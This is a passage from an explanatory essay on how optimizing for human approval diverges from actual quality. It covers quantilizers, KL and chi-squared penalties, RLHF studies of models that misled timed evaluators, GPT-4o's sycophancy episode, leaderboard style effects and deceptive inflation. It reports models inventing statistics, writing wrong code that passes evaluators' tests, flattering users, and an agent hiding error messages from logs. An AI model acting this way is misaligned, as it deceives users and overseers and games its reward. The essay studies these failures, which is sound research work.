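This limit holds however bad the ratings are. If each candidate has a 5 percent chance of being a convincing error, the limit is 20 percent with four candidates and 80 percent with 16, while the actual figures are 18.5 percent and 56 percent. With 20 or more candidates, the limit is 100 percent, so it provides no information.

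The limit also applies to each individual output, so the coverage coefficient of best-of-N is at most N, and the average overrating is at most ε√N. In the same example, ε is 0.27, so with four candidates the average overrating is at most 0.54 points, and its actual value is 0.22.

An ideal imitator sampled at a temperature of 1 makes each error exactly as often as its demonstrator, so the factor is 1 instead of N. A real imitator adds errors of its own, and if it serves as the base policy, best-of-N can multiply those too. If imperfect copying makes 1 percent of the imitator's outputs disastrous, best-of-16 can return a disastrous output nearly 15 percent of the time.

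The factor also compounds if the system selects repeatedly. Choosing the best of four complete plans makes a bad plan at most four times as common, but choosing the best of four options at each of ten steps can make it 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, times as common.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a multiplicative limit as a safety measure. Her *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes, ranks the base policy's actions by their rating and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as common as it is under the base policy. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most ten times the base policy's expected harm, including harm that the ratings ignore. In the example with convincing errors, all of the errors are in the top quarter of answers, so a 0.25-quantilizer returns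 one 20 percent of the time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that this guarantee can fail if unrated benefits offset unrated harms in the demonstrator's average. Suppose half of a demonstrator's actions do 1,000 points of good and the other half do 1,000 points of harm, none of which is counted in the rating. On average she does no net harm, but the top-rated half of her actions may all be harmful. If unrated benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee.

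Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one task, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and reinforcement learning produced a robot that leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task.

### What a KL penalty limits

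A KL penalty limits coverage loss only weakly. The coverage coefficient averages the factor by which outputs have become more likely, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that factor. An output that has become a billion times as likely therefore adds only 20.7 nats to the KL divergence, multiplied by the probability that the model now produces it.

The same KL divergence can allow very different amounts of harm. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base policy can produce an output about half the time even if the base policy produced it once in a billion. Best-of-N with 60,000 candidates also has a divergence of about 10 nats, but it can raise the frequency of such an output to at most 0.006 percent.

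#### Heavy-tailed rating errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if rating errors are *heavy-tailed*. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of one larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function as t grows, so enormous errors are not extremely rare.

Suppose a base policy's output scores above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy could produce outputs scoring above 1,000 in 1 percent of cases and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.15 nats. Another policy could produce outputs scoring above a million in 0.001 percent of cases, which would also raise the average by at least 10 points, but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. By going farther into the tail, a policy can reach any average score with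 almost no divergence. If the probability were e<sup>−t</sup> instead, which is light-tailed, both policies would need about 10 nats.

A policy that exploits heavy tails in this way behaves almost exactly like the base policy, so its average actual quality is also about the same, provided that actual quality is light-tailed. The developer sees a huge rise in the ratings without an improvement in quality. Kwa and colleagues prove only that such policies exist. Whether training produces one depends on the details of the procedure.

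If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of actual quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises actual quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the results mostly suggested light tails. For Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores of 16,000 chatbot-written texts looked roughly normally distributed, though the results for random tokens were less clear. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. If a chatbot produced the best of these in 1 percent of its outputs, its average score would rise by only about 0.02 points, and the change would require 13 nats of KL divergence. They did not search all possible texts, so stronger methods might still find larger errors.

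The assumption that rating errors are independent of actual quality is harder to defend. Gao and colleagues saw actual quality decline under optimization, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the outputs with large rating errors were also unusually bad. Outputs with convincing errors are an extreme case, because they are always wrong and evaluators overrate them. We therefore can't conclude that a KL penalty is safe just because rating errors have light tails.

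Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the score. But a cap can also introduce error by erasing large differences that are real. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one.

#### A base policy that is unsure about its demonstrator

KL penalties have another weakness when the base policy is an imitator. The developer wants the model to stay close to a trusted person but can only penalize its distance from the imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. For example, a demonstrator might never delete a user's files, while her imitator does so once in a thousand runs because the data doesn't rule it out. A model identical to the imitator would then have zero KL divergence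 from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the demonstrator.

Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable theory of how the demonstrator behaves and gives simpler theories more weight. For any theory that fits her past behavior, another predicts the same behavior until some new kind of event occurs, and predicts that she will pursue a high score from then on. The data fit both theories equally well because the event has never happened. The imitator gives the altered theory less weight only because it takes longer to write down.

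An approval optimizer can wait for such an event and then follow the altered theory. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, this adds at most 100 bits, or about 69 nats, to the KL divergence, no matter how long the model then optimizes its score. Adding demonstrations reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple events keep happening for the first time. Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem, since they keep encountering new road conditions even with enormous data sets.

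Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained a copy of it to write a teacher's lines in a conversation while the original model wrote the student's. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded. The training limited the teacher's total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because after those the original model gave more silence a high probability, so continuing added little.

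A divergence of 10 nats is enough for a model to always do something that the base policy did once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the trained model had probably moved farther from human behavior than its divergence from Mixtral suggested. In 89 percent of comparisons, GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to those of the model with the 20-nat limit. The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can exploit an imitator's simple, inhuman patterns, but it doesn't show that a language model would wait for a new event and then change its behavior.

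Their proposed remedy uses the cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, this probability is never higher than the demonstrator's own, so a policy within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. The system has to ask for help when the plausible models disagree too much. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several models but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

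### Penalties that limit coverage loss directly

If the loss depends on coverage, a developer can penalize coverage loss itself. The *chi-squared divergence* of a policy from the base policy is (C(π) − 1)/2, so a penalty on it raises the price of a high coverage coefficient. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, compare the two kinds of penalty. If scores range from 0 to R and the penalty has weight β, the largest factor by which an output can become more common is roughly

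$$e^{R/\beta} \;\text{ with a KL penalty} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 + \frac{R}{\beta} \;\text{ with a chi-squared penalty}$$

For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

The penalty is a form of *pessimism*, which means choosing what does well under the least favorable assumptions that the data allows. If the base policy hardly ever produces some kind of output, a high score for that output rests on few ratings, so a pessimistic method discounts it. With pessimism, the loss relative to a good policy depends only on how well the base policy covers that good policy, whereas an ordinary optimizer is safe only if the base policy covers every policy that training might choose.

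Huang and colleagues proved this in a 2024 paper for a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons and differs by one line from the popular direct preference optimization (DPO) algorithm. But their guarantee contains the factor e<sup>2R</sup>, which is about 22,000 if scores range over 5 points (R = 5). The limit on the loss shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so making up for that factor would take about 500 million times as many. The guarantee also assumes that the preferences behind the comparisons are correct, so it limits the damage from having too few comparisons but not from evaluators who prefer the wrong answer.

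### Best-of-N without the decline

For best-of-N, the 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues shows how the number of candidates affects the loss. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with R as the range of scores, their bound is

$$\frac{R \times C(\pi^*)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

More candidates make it more likely that at least one is good, so the left term shrinks. But they also bring in more rare outputs with mistaken ratings, so the right term grows. With the best choice of N, the loss is proportional to ε<sup>2/3</sup>. For ε = 0.01 and the other quantities at 1, that is about 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the best possible method. The paper proves that, in the worst case, no choice of N does better.

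Best-of-N does badly here because N determines both how widely it searches and how strongly the ratings affect its choice. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, *inference-time pessimism*, controls these separately. It draws N candidates and uses their scores to calculate a cutoff, λ. It then draws fresh candidates one at a time, rejects those that score below λ, accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to its score minus λ, and returns the first one it accepts. This approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty, without any training.

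In the example with convincing errors, setting β to 0.2 puts the cutoff at about 0.78. The program then rejects every visible error and accepts every convincing error and about 53 percent of the correct answers. Its output is 89 percent correct answers and 11 percent convincing errors, and these shares do not change as N grows. With best-of-N, convincing errors would make up nearly all answers at 100 candidates.

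Huang and colleagues observed the same difference on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while their algorithm's accuracy did not fall.

Even with pessimism, the share of convincing errors in the example rose from 5 to 11 percent. The base policy produces these errors often enough for evaluators to rate many of them, so the ratings are wrong but not uncertain. A chi-squared penalty only slows the growth of these errors, and if β is 0.01 or less, the output consists entirely of them.

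### Can anyone check the assumptions?

| Limit | What it assumes | Can a developer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of at most 2ε | No rating of any output is off by more than ε | Not for open-ended text |
| Typical error times the square root of coverage | Known average error on the base policy's outputs, and known coverage | The error, yes, with a trusted standard; the coverage of the best policy, no |
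| Errors at most N times as common | All candidates come from the base policy | Yes |
| Quality grows as the KL penalty weakens | Rating errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, which has no upper limit | Tails only in part; independence only where actual quality is known |
| Loss under a chi-squared penalty | Known average error, a base policy that covers a good policy, and a suitable β | The error, yes; the other two, not directly |
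| Closeness to the demonstrator through a cautious imitator | The correct model of the demonstrator is among the plausible ones | No |

The coverage of the trained policy is also hard to measure. A developer can sample its outputs and compare their probabilities under the two models. But a few very rare outputs can account for most of the coefficient, and a sample may miss them.

The factor N requires no assumption about the ratings, and a developer knows it before anyone rates anything. To turn it into a limit on the error rate, the developer also needs to know how common the error is under the base policy. If a trusted panel checks 3,000 of the base policy's outputs and finds no errors of a given kind, then such errors occur in less than 0.1 percent of outputs, with about 95 percent confidence. Choosing the best of 16 candidates then keeps the rate below 1.6 percent, but with 1,000 candidates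 the limit is 100 percent.

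## How far does perceived quality rise above actual quality after training?

A trusted panel can also help measure how much evaluators overrate a model. The panel, or a full set of tests, determines which outputs are correct. Evaluators with only a few minutes per output then judge the same outputs. If half of the outputs are correct and the evaluators approve 63 percent, perceived quality exceeds actual quality by 13 percentage points.

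This gap can be small even when evaluators are often wrong, because approving a wrong output widens it and rejecting a correct one narrows it. If both kinds of mistake are expressed as shares of all outputs, then

$$\text{approval} - \text{correctness} = \text{wrong approved} - \text{correct rejected}$$
$$\text{evaluation error rate} = \text{wrong approved} + \text{correct rejected}$$

If evaluators judge 100 answers, half of them correct, and approve 20 of the wrong ones but reject 20 of the correct ones, they approve 50 in all. There is then no gap between perceived and actual quality, although they have misjudged 40 answers. If training then makes the wrong answers more convincing and the evaluators approve 33 of them, the gap grows to 13 points and the error rate rises from 40 to 53 percent. The *false approval rate*, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve, rises from 40 to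 66 percent.

### An experiment with timed evaluators

Wen and colleagues made all of these measurements on language models before and after RLHF. The starting models were imitators, one trained on 531 examples of answers with supporting arguments and the other on 2,148 reference programs. The study therefore compares each imitator with an approval optimizer built on it.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Three to five people had settled the correct answers without a time limit. The researchers kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. They hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The evaluators saw the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. For the programming task,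 ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct judgments.

Two of the three training runs were on questions. For one of these, the reward model was trained to predict how people judged arguments about QuALITY passages in an earlier study. For the other, it was trained on 38,716 comparisons made on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers from two chatbots. The third run, on programming, used the two simplest tests as its reward.

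| | Questions, specialized reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the runs, so nearly all of the rise in approval widened the gap between perceived and actual quality. By the end of the first run, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

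Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions that both models got wrong. Otherwise the rate could have risen just because training had removed the errors that were easiest to spot. They also checked whether the evaluators had become careless. On the passages, evaluators used the full three minutes with both models, and on the programs they spent slightly longer on the optimizer's (558 seconds, compared with 540). Error rates rose for 71, 76 and 90 percent of evaluators in the three runs. However, the programming result comes from only ten people and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

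In a control run, the researchers rewarded the models for actual correctness instead. Correctness rose, and the false approval rate increased much less. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make wrong outputs more convincing, and that the flaws in the reward were responsible. On the passages, the control model's arguments were generally unconvincing because its training hadn't rewarded good arguments, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure.

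### How the errors changed

Both question-answering models made up evidence. The imitator's was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to its answer, and evaluators noticed. The optimizer's was more relevant. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The imitator also sometimes argued for one option and then defended the other, while the optimizer argued consistently for one. The optimizer's fallacies were subtler, and evaluators accepted more of its wrong answers with full confidence.

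The imitator's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the optimizer's wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though its training had never included those tests. For one problem, the optimizer's program passed 26.8 percent of the full test suite and the imitator's passed 58.3 percent, but only the optimizer's program passed the evaluators' tests.

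The optimizer's code was also harder to read. It had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators couldn't easily find mistakes by reading it and had to rely on tests. It also contained fewer of the mistakes they looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Training that selects for code that passes a few quick checks leaves errors those checks don't catch, so an evaluator who relies on the same checks will miss them.

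Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the errors with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier research had used a similar probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared. That probe scored 99.3 percent on a measure where guessing gives 50 percent. On Wen and colleagues' programming model, the best version of the probe did little better than guessing. This may be because a model that has drifted toward plausible mistakes lacks the distinct mode for writing bad code that the deliberately trained model had. Whatever the reason, a detector that works on planted errors may miss the ones that ordinary training produces.

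### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend this study and came to doubt it. They reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward model and, as in the original, reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The imitator that Wen and colleagues released with their code also chose B for 88.5 percent of questions.

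A model that always gives the same letter isn't using the story. The cause was in the training code, which cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2, the model being trained, can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, so some shortening was necessary, but far less than this. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to determine the answer, and for 86 to 88 percent of questions it judged that they didn't. This is one model's judgment, but GPT-4o answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly when given the full story, so it could evidently follow the material.

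The reward model had even less information, because it received the question, the two options and the argument but none of the story. It could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it. The model in training usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, so the main way left to raise the score was to learn to be persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run with the full story available to both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward rose with it. (A training curve in the same article starts at 36 percent, which is below chance. Some of the early answers were probably unusable, so part of the improvement may have come from learning the required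 format. The final accuracy is still far above guessing.)

Another run complicates their explanation. They kept the new model and the reasoning step but withheld the story, as in the original setup. Accuracy stayed near chance, as one would expect, but *reward hacking*, their term for rising reward combined with falling accuracy, didn't return. So the missing text can't have been the whole cause, although at one point they attribute the effect entirely to it. Either the newer model or the reasoning step must also have mattered, and they lacked the computing budget to find out which.

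Their definition matters here too, because a model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Wen and colleagues had found that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. Only human evaluators could have shown whether this happened in the new runs, and Chandna and colleagues didn't use any. They also reran only one of the three settings. They argue that the specialized reward model has the same defect because it never received the story either, but they didn't test this.

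On programming tasks, the researchers found that the program cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited solutions to 384 tokens. They suspect that this limit pushed the model toward dense code, which would make its solutions harder to read for reasons unrelated to approval.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors consider the missing information part of the design, since people judging long texts also work with limited information. In their reply, the original authors add that hurried reviewers can't check a long article against every answer, and that popular training software often truncates text. They concede that where unintended deception begins is debatable. The analogy to hurried reviewers is only partly convincing. The evaluators in the experiment had just three minutes with the passage, but the reward model didn't have the passage at all.

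### What is left of the finding

The human measurements still stand. The evaluators, who had the complete passage, accepted many more wrong answers from the optimizer than from the imitator, and Chandna and colleagues don't dispute this. They object to treating the optimizer as a product of ordinary RLHF. A developer who gave both models enough information might have got a model that was mostly right, with a much smaller gap or none. The figures of 65 and 70 percent therefore can't be used to estimate what a typical assistant does.

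The programming result is better supported. Most problem descriptions were complete, and the reward was a plausible imitation of how the evaluators tested code. Training against two simple tests easily explains why wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests. A length limit could explain why programs were dense, but not why wrong ones passed. The control run also showed that the programming model could learn to write more correct programs when the full test suite determined its reward.

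The two studies suggest that the gap grows most when a model can't find the right answer and the reward can't distinguish it from a wrong one. In the rerun with full stories, answering correctly was an effective way to raise the score, even though the reward model was trained on ordinary preference votes. Leading developers are unlikely to cut off nine tenths of a text by accident, but the missing stories crudely simulate a situation that can also arise when a problem is too hard for the model and a reviewer can't check the result.

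### The gap before approval training

The "before" figures in the table measure the same gap for imitators. Evaluators accepted 41 to 47 percent of the imitator's wrong answers and 30 percent of its wrong programs, even though it had not been trained for approval. An overseer therefore can't assume that she will recognize an imitator's mistakes just because they weren't selected for being convincing.

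Those evaluators also rejected many correct outputs, so the imitators were not greatly overrated overall. Chandna and colleagues put the imitator's accuracy at about 52 percent on the questions and 35 percent on the programs. With the error rates in the table, these figures imply that evaluators approved the imitator's answers about as often as they were correct, within 4 percentage points either way, and its programs about 7 points more often than they were correct. These estimates are rough because the false approval rates cover only questions that both models got wrong. Still, they suggest that the imitators' perceived quality was fairly close to their actual quality and that training for approval widened the gap.

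This evidence is a by-product of a study about RLHF, and it covers two small models, one of which nearly always chose the same letter. In a proper test, the same evaluators would judge imitators of different sizes, or imitators trained on different people. It would also help to know how often evaluators accept the demonstrators' own mistakes. If people also accept 30 percent of a demonstrator's wrong programs, the imitator has only passed on errors that were already hard to see.

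### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw a gap of this kind in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company began releasing the update on April 24, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday.

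The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

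Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' response and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

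In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy flattery today and find it tiresome after a week, or act on it and regret it. The user's later opinion can then serve as a more trusted standard than the first rating. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The episode is good evidence that approval can diverge from quality in a product that 500 million people were using every week. It provides little evidence of how large the gap was, because OpenAI published neither approval rates nor a measure of actual quality. The explanation also comes from OpenAI itself, which wrote this "early assessment" within days, and the update combined several changes.

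Research on sycophancy doesn't supply the missing numbers. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the common ways of measuring it, such as asking a model "Are you sure?" and counting how often it abandons a correct answer. None of the studies reviewed measured how people perceived the sycophantic answers. Such tests can show that a model abandons correct answers when questioned, but not whether users rated it more highly for doing so.

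### Raw and style-controlled rankings

Chatbot Arena offers far more data, though without a trusted standard. Visitors type in a question, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry score to the votes and ranks the models by it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group then running the site, tried to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. It added a term for style to the formula:

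$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z$$

The β values are the models' scores, z is the difference in a style feature between the two answers, and γ is the effect of that feature on the vote. For length, z is the difference in token counts divided by their sum, then rescaled, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much larger difference than 520 against 500. The full analysis controlled for length, headers, bold text and lists together.

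Length had the strongest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. If two models have the same score and z is 1, the one with the longer answer gets about 56 percent of the votes. When the analysis left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

The correction moved some models a long way. These are ranks on the overall leaderboard in August 2024, where models with statistically similar scores could share a rank:

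| Model | Raw rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Five models shared sixth place in the raw ranking, but with style control their ranks ranged from fourth to eighteenth. Large differences persisted into the next year. Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of that June's rankings, lists an xAI model third in the raw ranking and eighth with style control.

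In 2025 the site, now called Arena, extended the analysis to emojis and tone, using another language model to classify how positive each answer sounded. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, which Arena attributes to users who had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. After Arena corrected for emojis and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose.

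The experimental Llama model shows how tuning for votes can raise a model's ranking. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the model had reached second place and that users noticed the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference". Willison also quotes an interview in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that tuning a version to get near the top had been relatively easy, and that the released version, without this tuning, ranked lower.

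Meta may also have benefited from luck. A news digest, *Alibaba outdoes itself with latest open models*, summarizes a study claiming that Meta privately tested 27 variants and published only the best result. Chatbot Arena disputes the study. If the claim is right, Meta applied best-of-N to whole models. Even if all 27 had been equally popular, the highest score would have overstated its model's true popularity by about two standard errors on average.

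The difference between the raw and the corrected rank does not measure false approval, and both LMSYS and Arena caution that their analyses are observational. Controlling for length can take away credit that a model deserves, because a worked solution to a math problem is longer than a bare answer and also more likely to be right. A short, plain answer that is convincingly wrong, meanwhile, keeps all of its votes. The corrected ratings still reflect voters' opinions, with one known influence removed.

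The site has kept finding such influences. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two more from May 2026, in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the formula. In June 2026 it also launched a ranking of AI agents that considers both votes and what users do, such as whether they download the finished file or have to ask again. These actions are harder to influence with a pleasant tone than votes are, though a user who downloads a file may not yet know that it contains mistakes. An index added in October covers failures such as unauthorized actions and "deceptive completion".

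### Paid annotators and users

The votes on Chatbot Arena and the ratings in ChatGPT come from users, who judge answers to their own questions. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that the site's video section, opened in August 2025, was the first where people could vote on responses to prompts they had not written. In RLHF as developers usually describe it, paid annotators follow instructions and judge answers to other people's questions.

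As evaluators, users have the advantage of knowing what they meant by the question, and they may find out whether the advice worked. But they may also be more inclined to reward agreement, as Shapira and colleagues suspect. Wen and colleagues describe the typical Arena voter as untrained, anonymous and willing to spend perhaps a minute. Their own evaluators had to pass a trial, which 10 of 45 candidates failed in one task and 10 of 20 in the other. A developer can screen annotators in the same way.

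Style also misleads paid raters. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that they rated answers containing factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Its proposed fix, rating accuracy and other qualities separately, significantly improved language models' ratings, particularly on factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowd workers' ratings.

Chandna and colleagues distinguish users from annotators. They accept that training on user feedback has led models in real products to mislead people, but they don't think we can learn much from the original study about training on annotator feedback. The GPT-4o episode and the leaderboard results also concern users. For annotators, the evidence of a large gap after training comes mainly from the programming experiment, which had ten evaluators and an automatic reward.

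However, the two kinds of feedback overlap somewhat. In the second run on QuALITY, the reward model was trained on the votes of Arena users, yet the resulting arguments persuaded paid evaluators who could read the passage and were paid more for correct answers. Defects in that run make the size of the effect uncertain. But if habits that please users also persuade annotators, a developer can't rely on paid reviewers to notice a problem that came from user ratings.

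## Why are errors selected against an evaluator hard for that evaluator to detect?

A developer who worries that an evaluator has missed some errors can ask her to look again, which helps if she misses errors at random. If she has an 80 percent chance of catching each error on each look, her second look finds 80 percent of what her first look missed. But a second look doesn't help with the kinds of errors she always accepts.

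Training for approval works like a long series of second looks. Suppose a model starts with w<sub>k</sub> errors of kind k, and the evaluator catches each one with probability c<sub>k</sub> every time she looks. If every error she catches disappears, the number left after n looks is

$$w_k (1 - c_k)^n$$

Suppose an evaluator is checking work with 80 obvious errors, which she catches 90 percent of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which she catches 10 percent of the time. On her first look, she finds 74 of the 100. Of the 26 that remain, 18 are subtle, so on her second look she finds only 35 percent of them. On her third, she finds 14 percent of the 17 still left. She finds a smaller share each time, though she is just as careful, because nearly all the errors she would recognize are gone.

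Training removes the errors that the evaluator marks down, so the remaining errors are mostly ones she accepts, and asking her to check again reveals little. Training can also add errors she likes, because a model that stops making one error produces something else in its place. Both effects depend on strong optimization pressure. After a short training run, many obvious errors remain, and she can still find them.

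An imitator's training includes no such filter. It copies errors because the demonstrator made them, whether or not an evaluator would notice.

### Estimating how many errors are left

Suppose an imitator's programs contain 100 errors, and two reviewers, Ann and Ben, each catch 80 percent of them independently. Ann finds 80. Ben finds 64 of those, plus 16 of the 20 that Ann missed, so he also finds 80. Together they have found 96, and they can estimate the total from the overlap. Ben caught 64 of Ann's 80 errors, or 80 percent, so the 80 errors he found are probably about 80 percent of all the errors there are:

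$$\text{total} \approx \frac{\text{found by Ann} \times \text{found by Ben}}{\text{found by both}} = \frac{80 \times 80}{64} = 100$$

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch have marks.

The numbers here are only an illustration. The method assumes that Ann and Ben report only real errors and work independently, and that all errors are about equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that 75 of the errors are so obvious that both reviewers always catch them, while each reviewer catches only a fifth of the other 25. Ann and Ben still find 80 each, but now they have 76 in common. The formula gives a total of about 84, which is how many they have found between them. They would conclude that they had found everything, although 16 errors remain.

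Now suppose the developer trains the imitator for Ann's approval until it makes 100 errors that she accepts. Ann finds none, so there is no overlap, and the formula divides zero by zero. If she finds one by luck, the estimate is either 80, when Ben also found it, or infinite, when he didn't.

Ben still finds 80 errors if he doesn't share Ann's blind spots. If he shares her blind spots for 70 of the errors and catches 80 percent of the other 30, he finds 24. If he shares them for all 100, he finds none. Two clean reports are therefore weak evidence that the code is correct if Ann and Ben learned to review code from the same checklist.

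### What the evaluator can't see

An evaluator can reason well and still approve an error because she sees only part of what the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes RLHF under this condition, called partial observability. In one example, an AI agent must install CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics cards, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can set the installation to discard error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

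Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −7 (because the user finds out later), and skipping the installation 0. Half of all attempts succeed. An agent that shows its errors then earns 2.5 points on average, and one that hides them earns 1.5. But if the evaluator thinks an empty log has a 10 percent chance of hiding a failure and otherwise means the agent skipped the installation, she values it at −0.7. The agent that hides its errors then appears to earn 4.65 points, so training favors it. Her ratings would favor the agent that shows its errors only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 71 percent.

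Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. For each run, they define the evaluator's overestimation as the amount by which perceived quality exceeds actual quality, and her underestimation as the amount by which it falls short. Averaged over a policy's runs,

$$\text{perceived quality} = \text{actual quality} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the best policy, it has a higher average overestimation and looks better to the evaluator. It shows *overjustification* if, compared with the best policy, it has a lower average underestimation but is worse, because it gives up too much to prove what it has done. For example, a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week could report last week's work in 15 minutes and then discuss what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour on the report. The advisor learns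 more about the work, but they have no time left to plan.

At least one of these failures must occur whenever training for approval picks a policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse, because in the equation, perceived quality can rise while actual quality falls only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. Lang and colleagues prove this assuming infinite rating data and evaluators whose view of each run involves no randomness.

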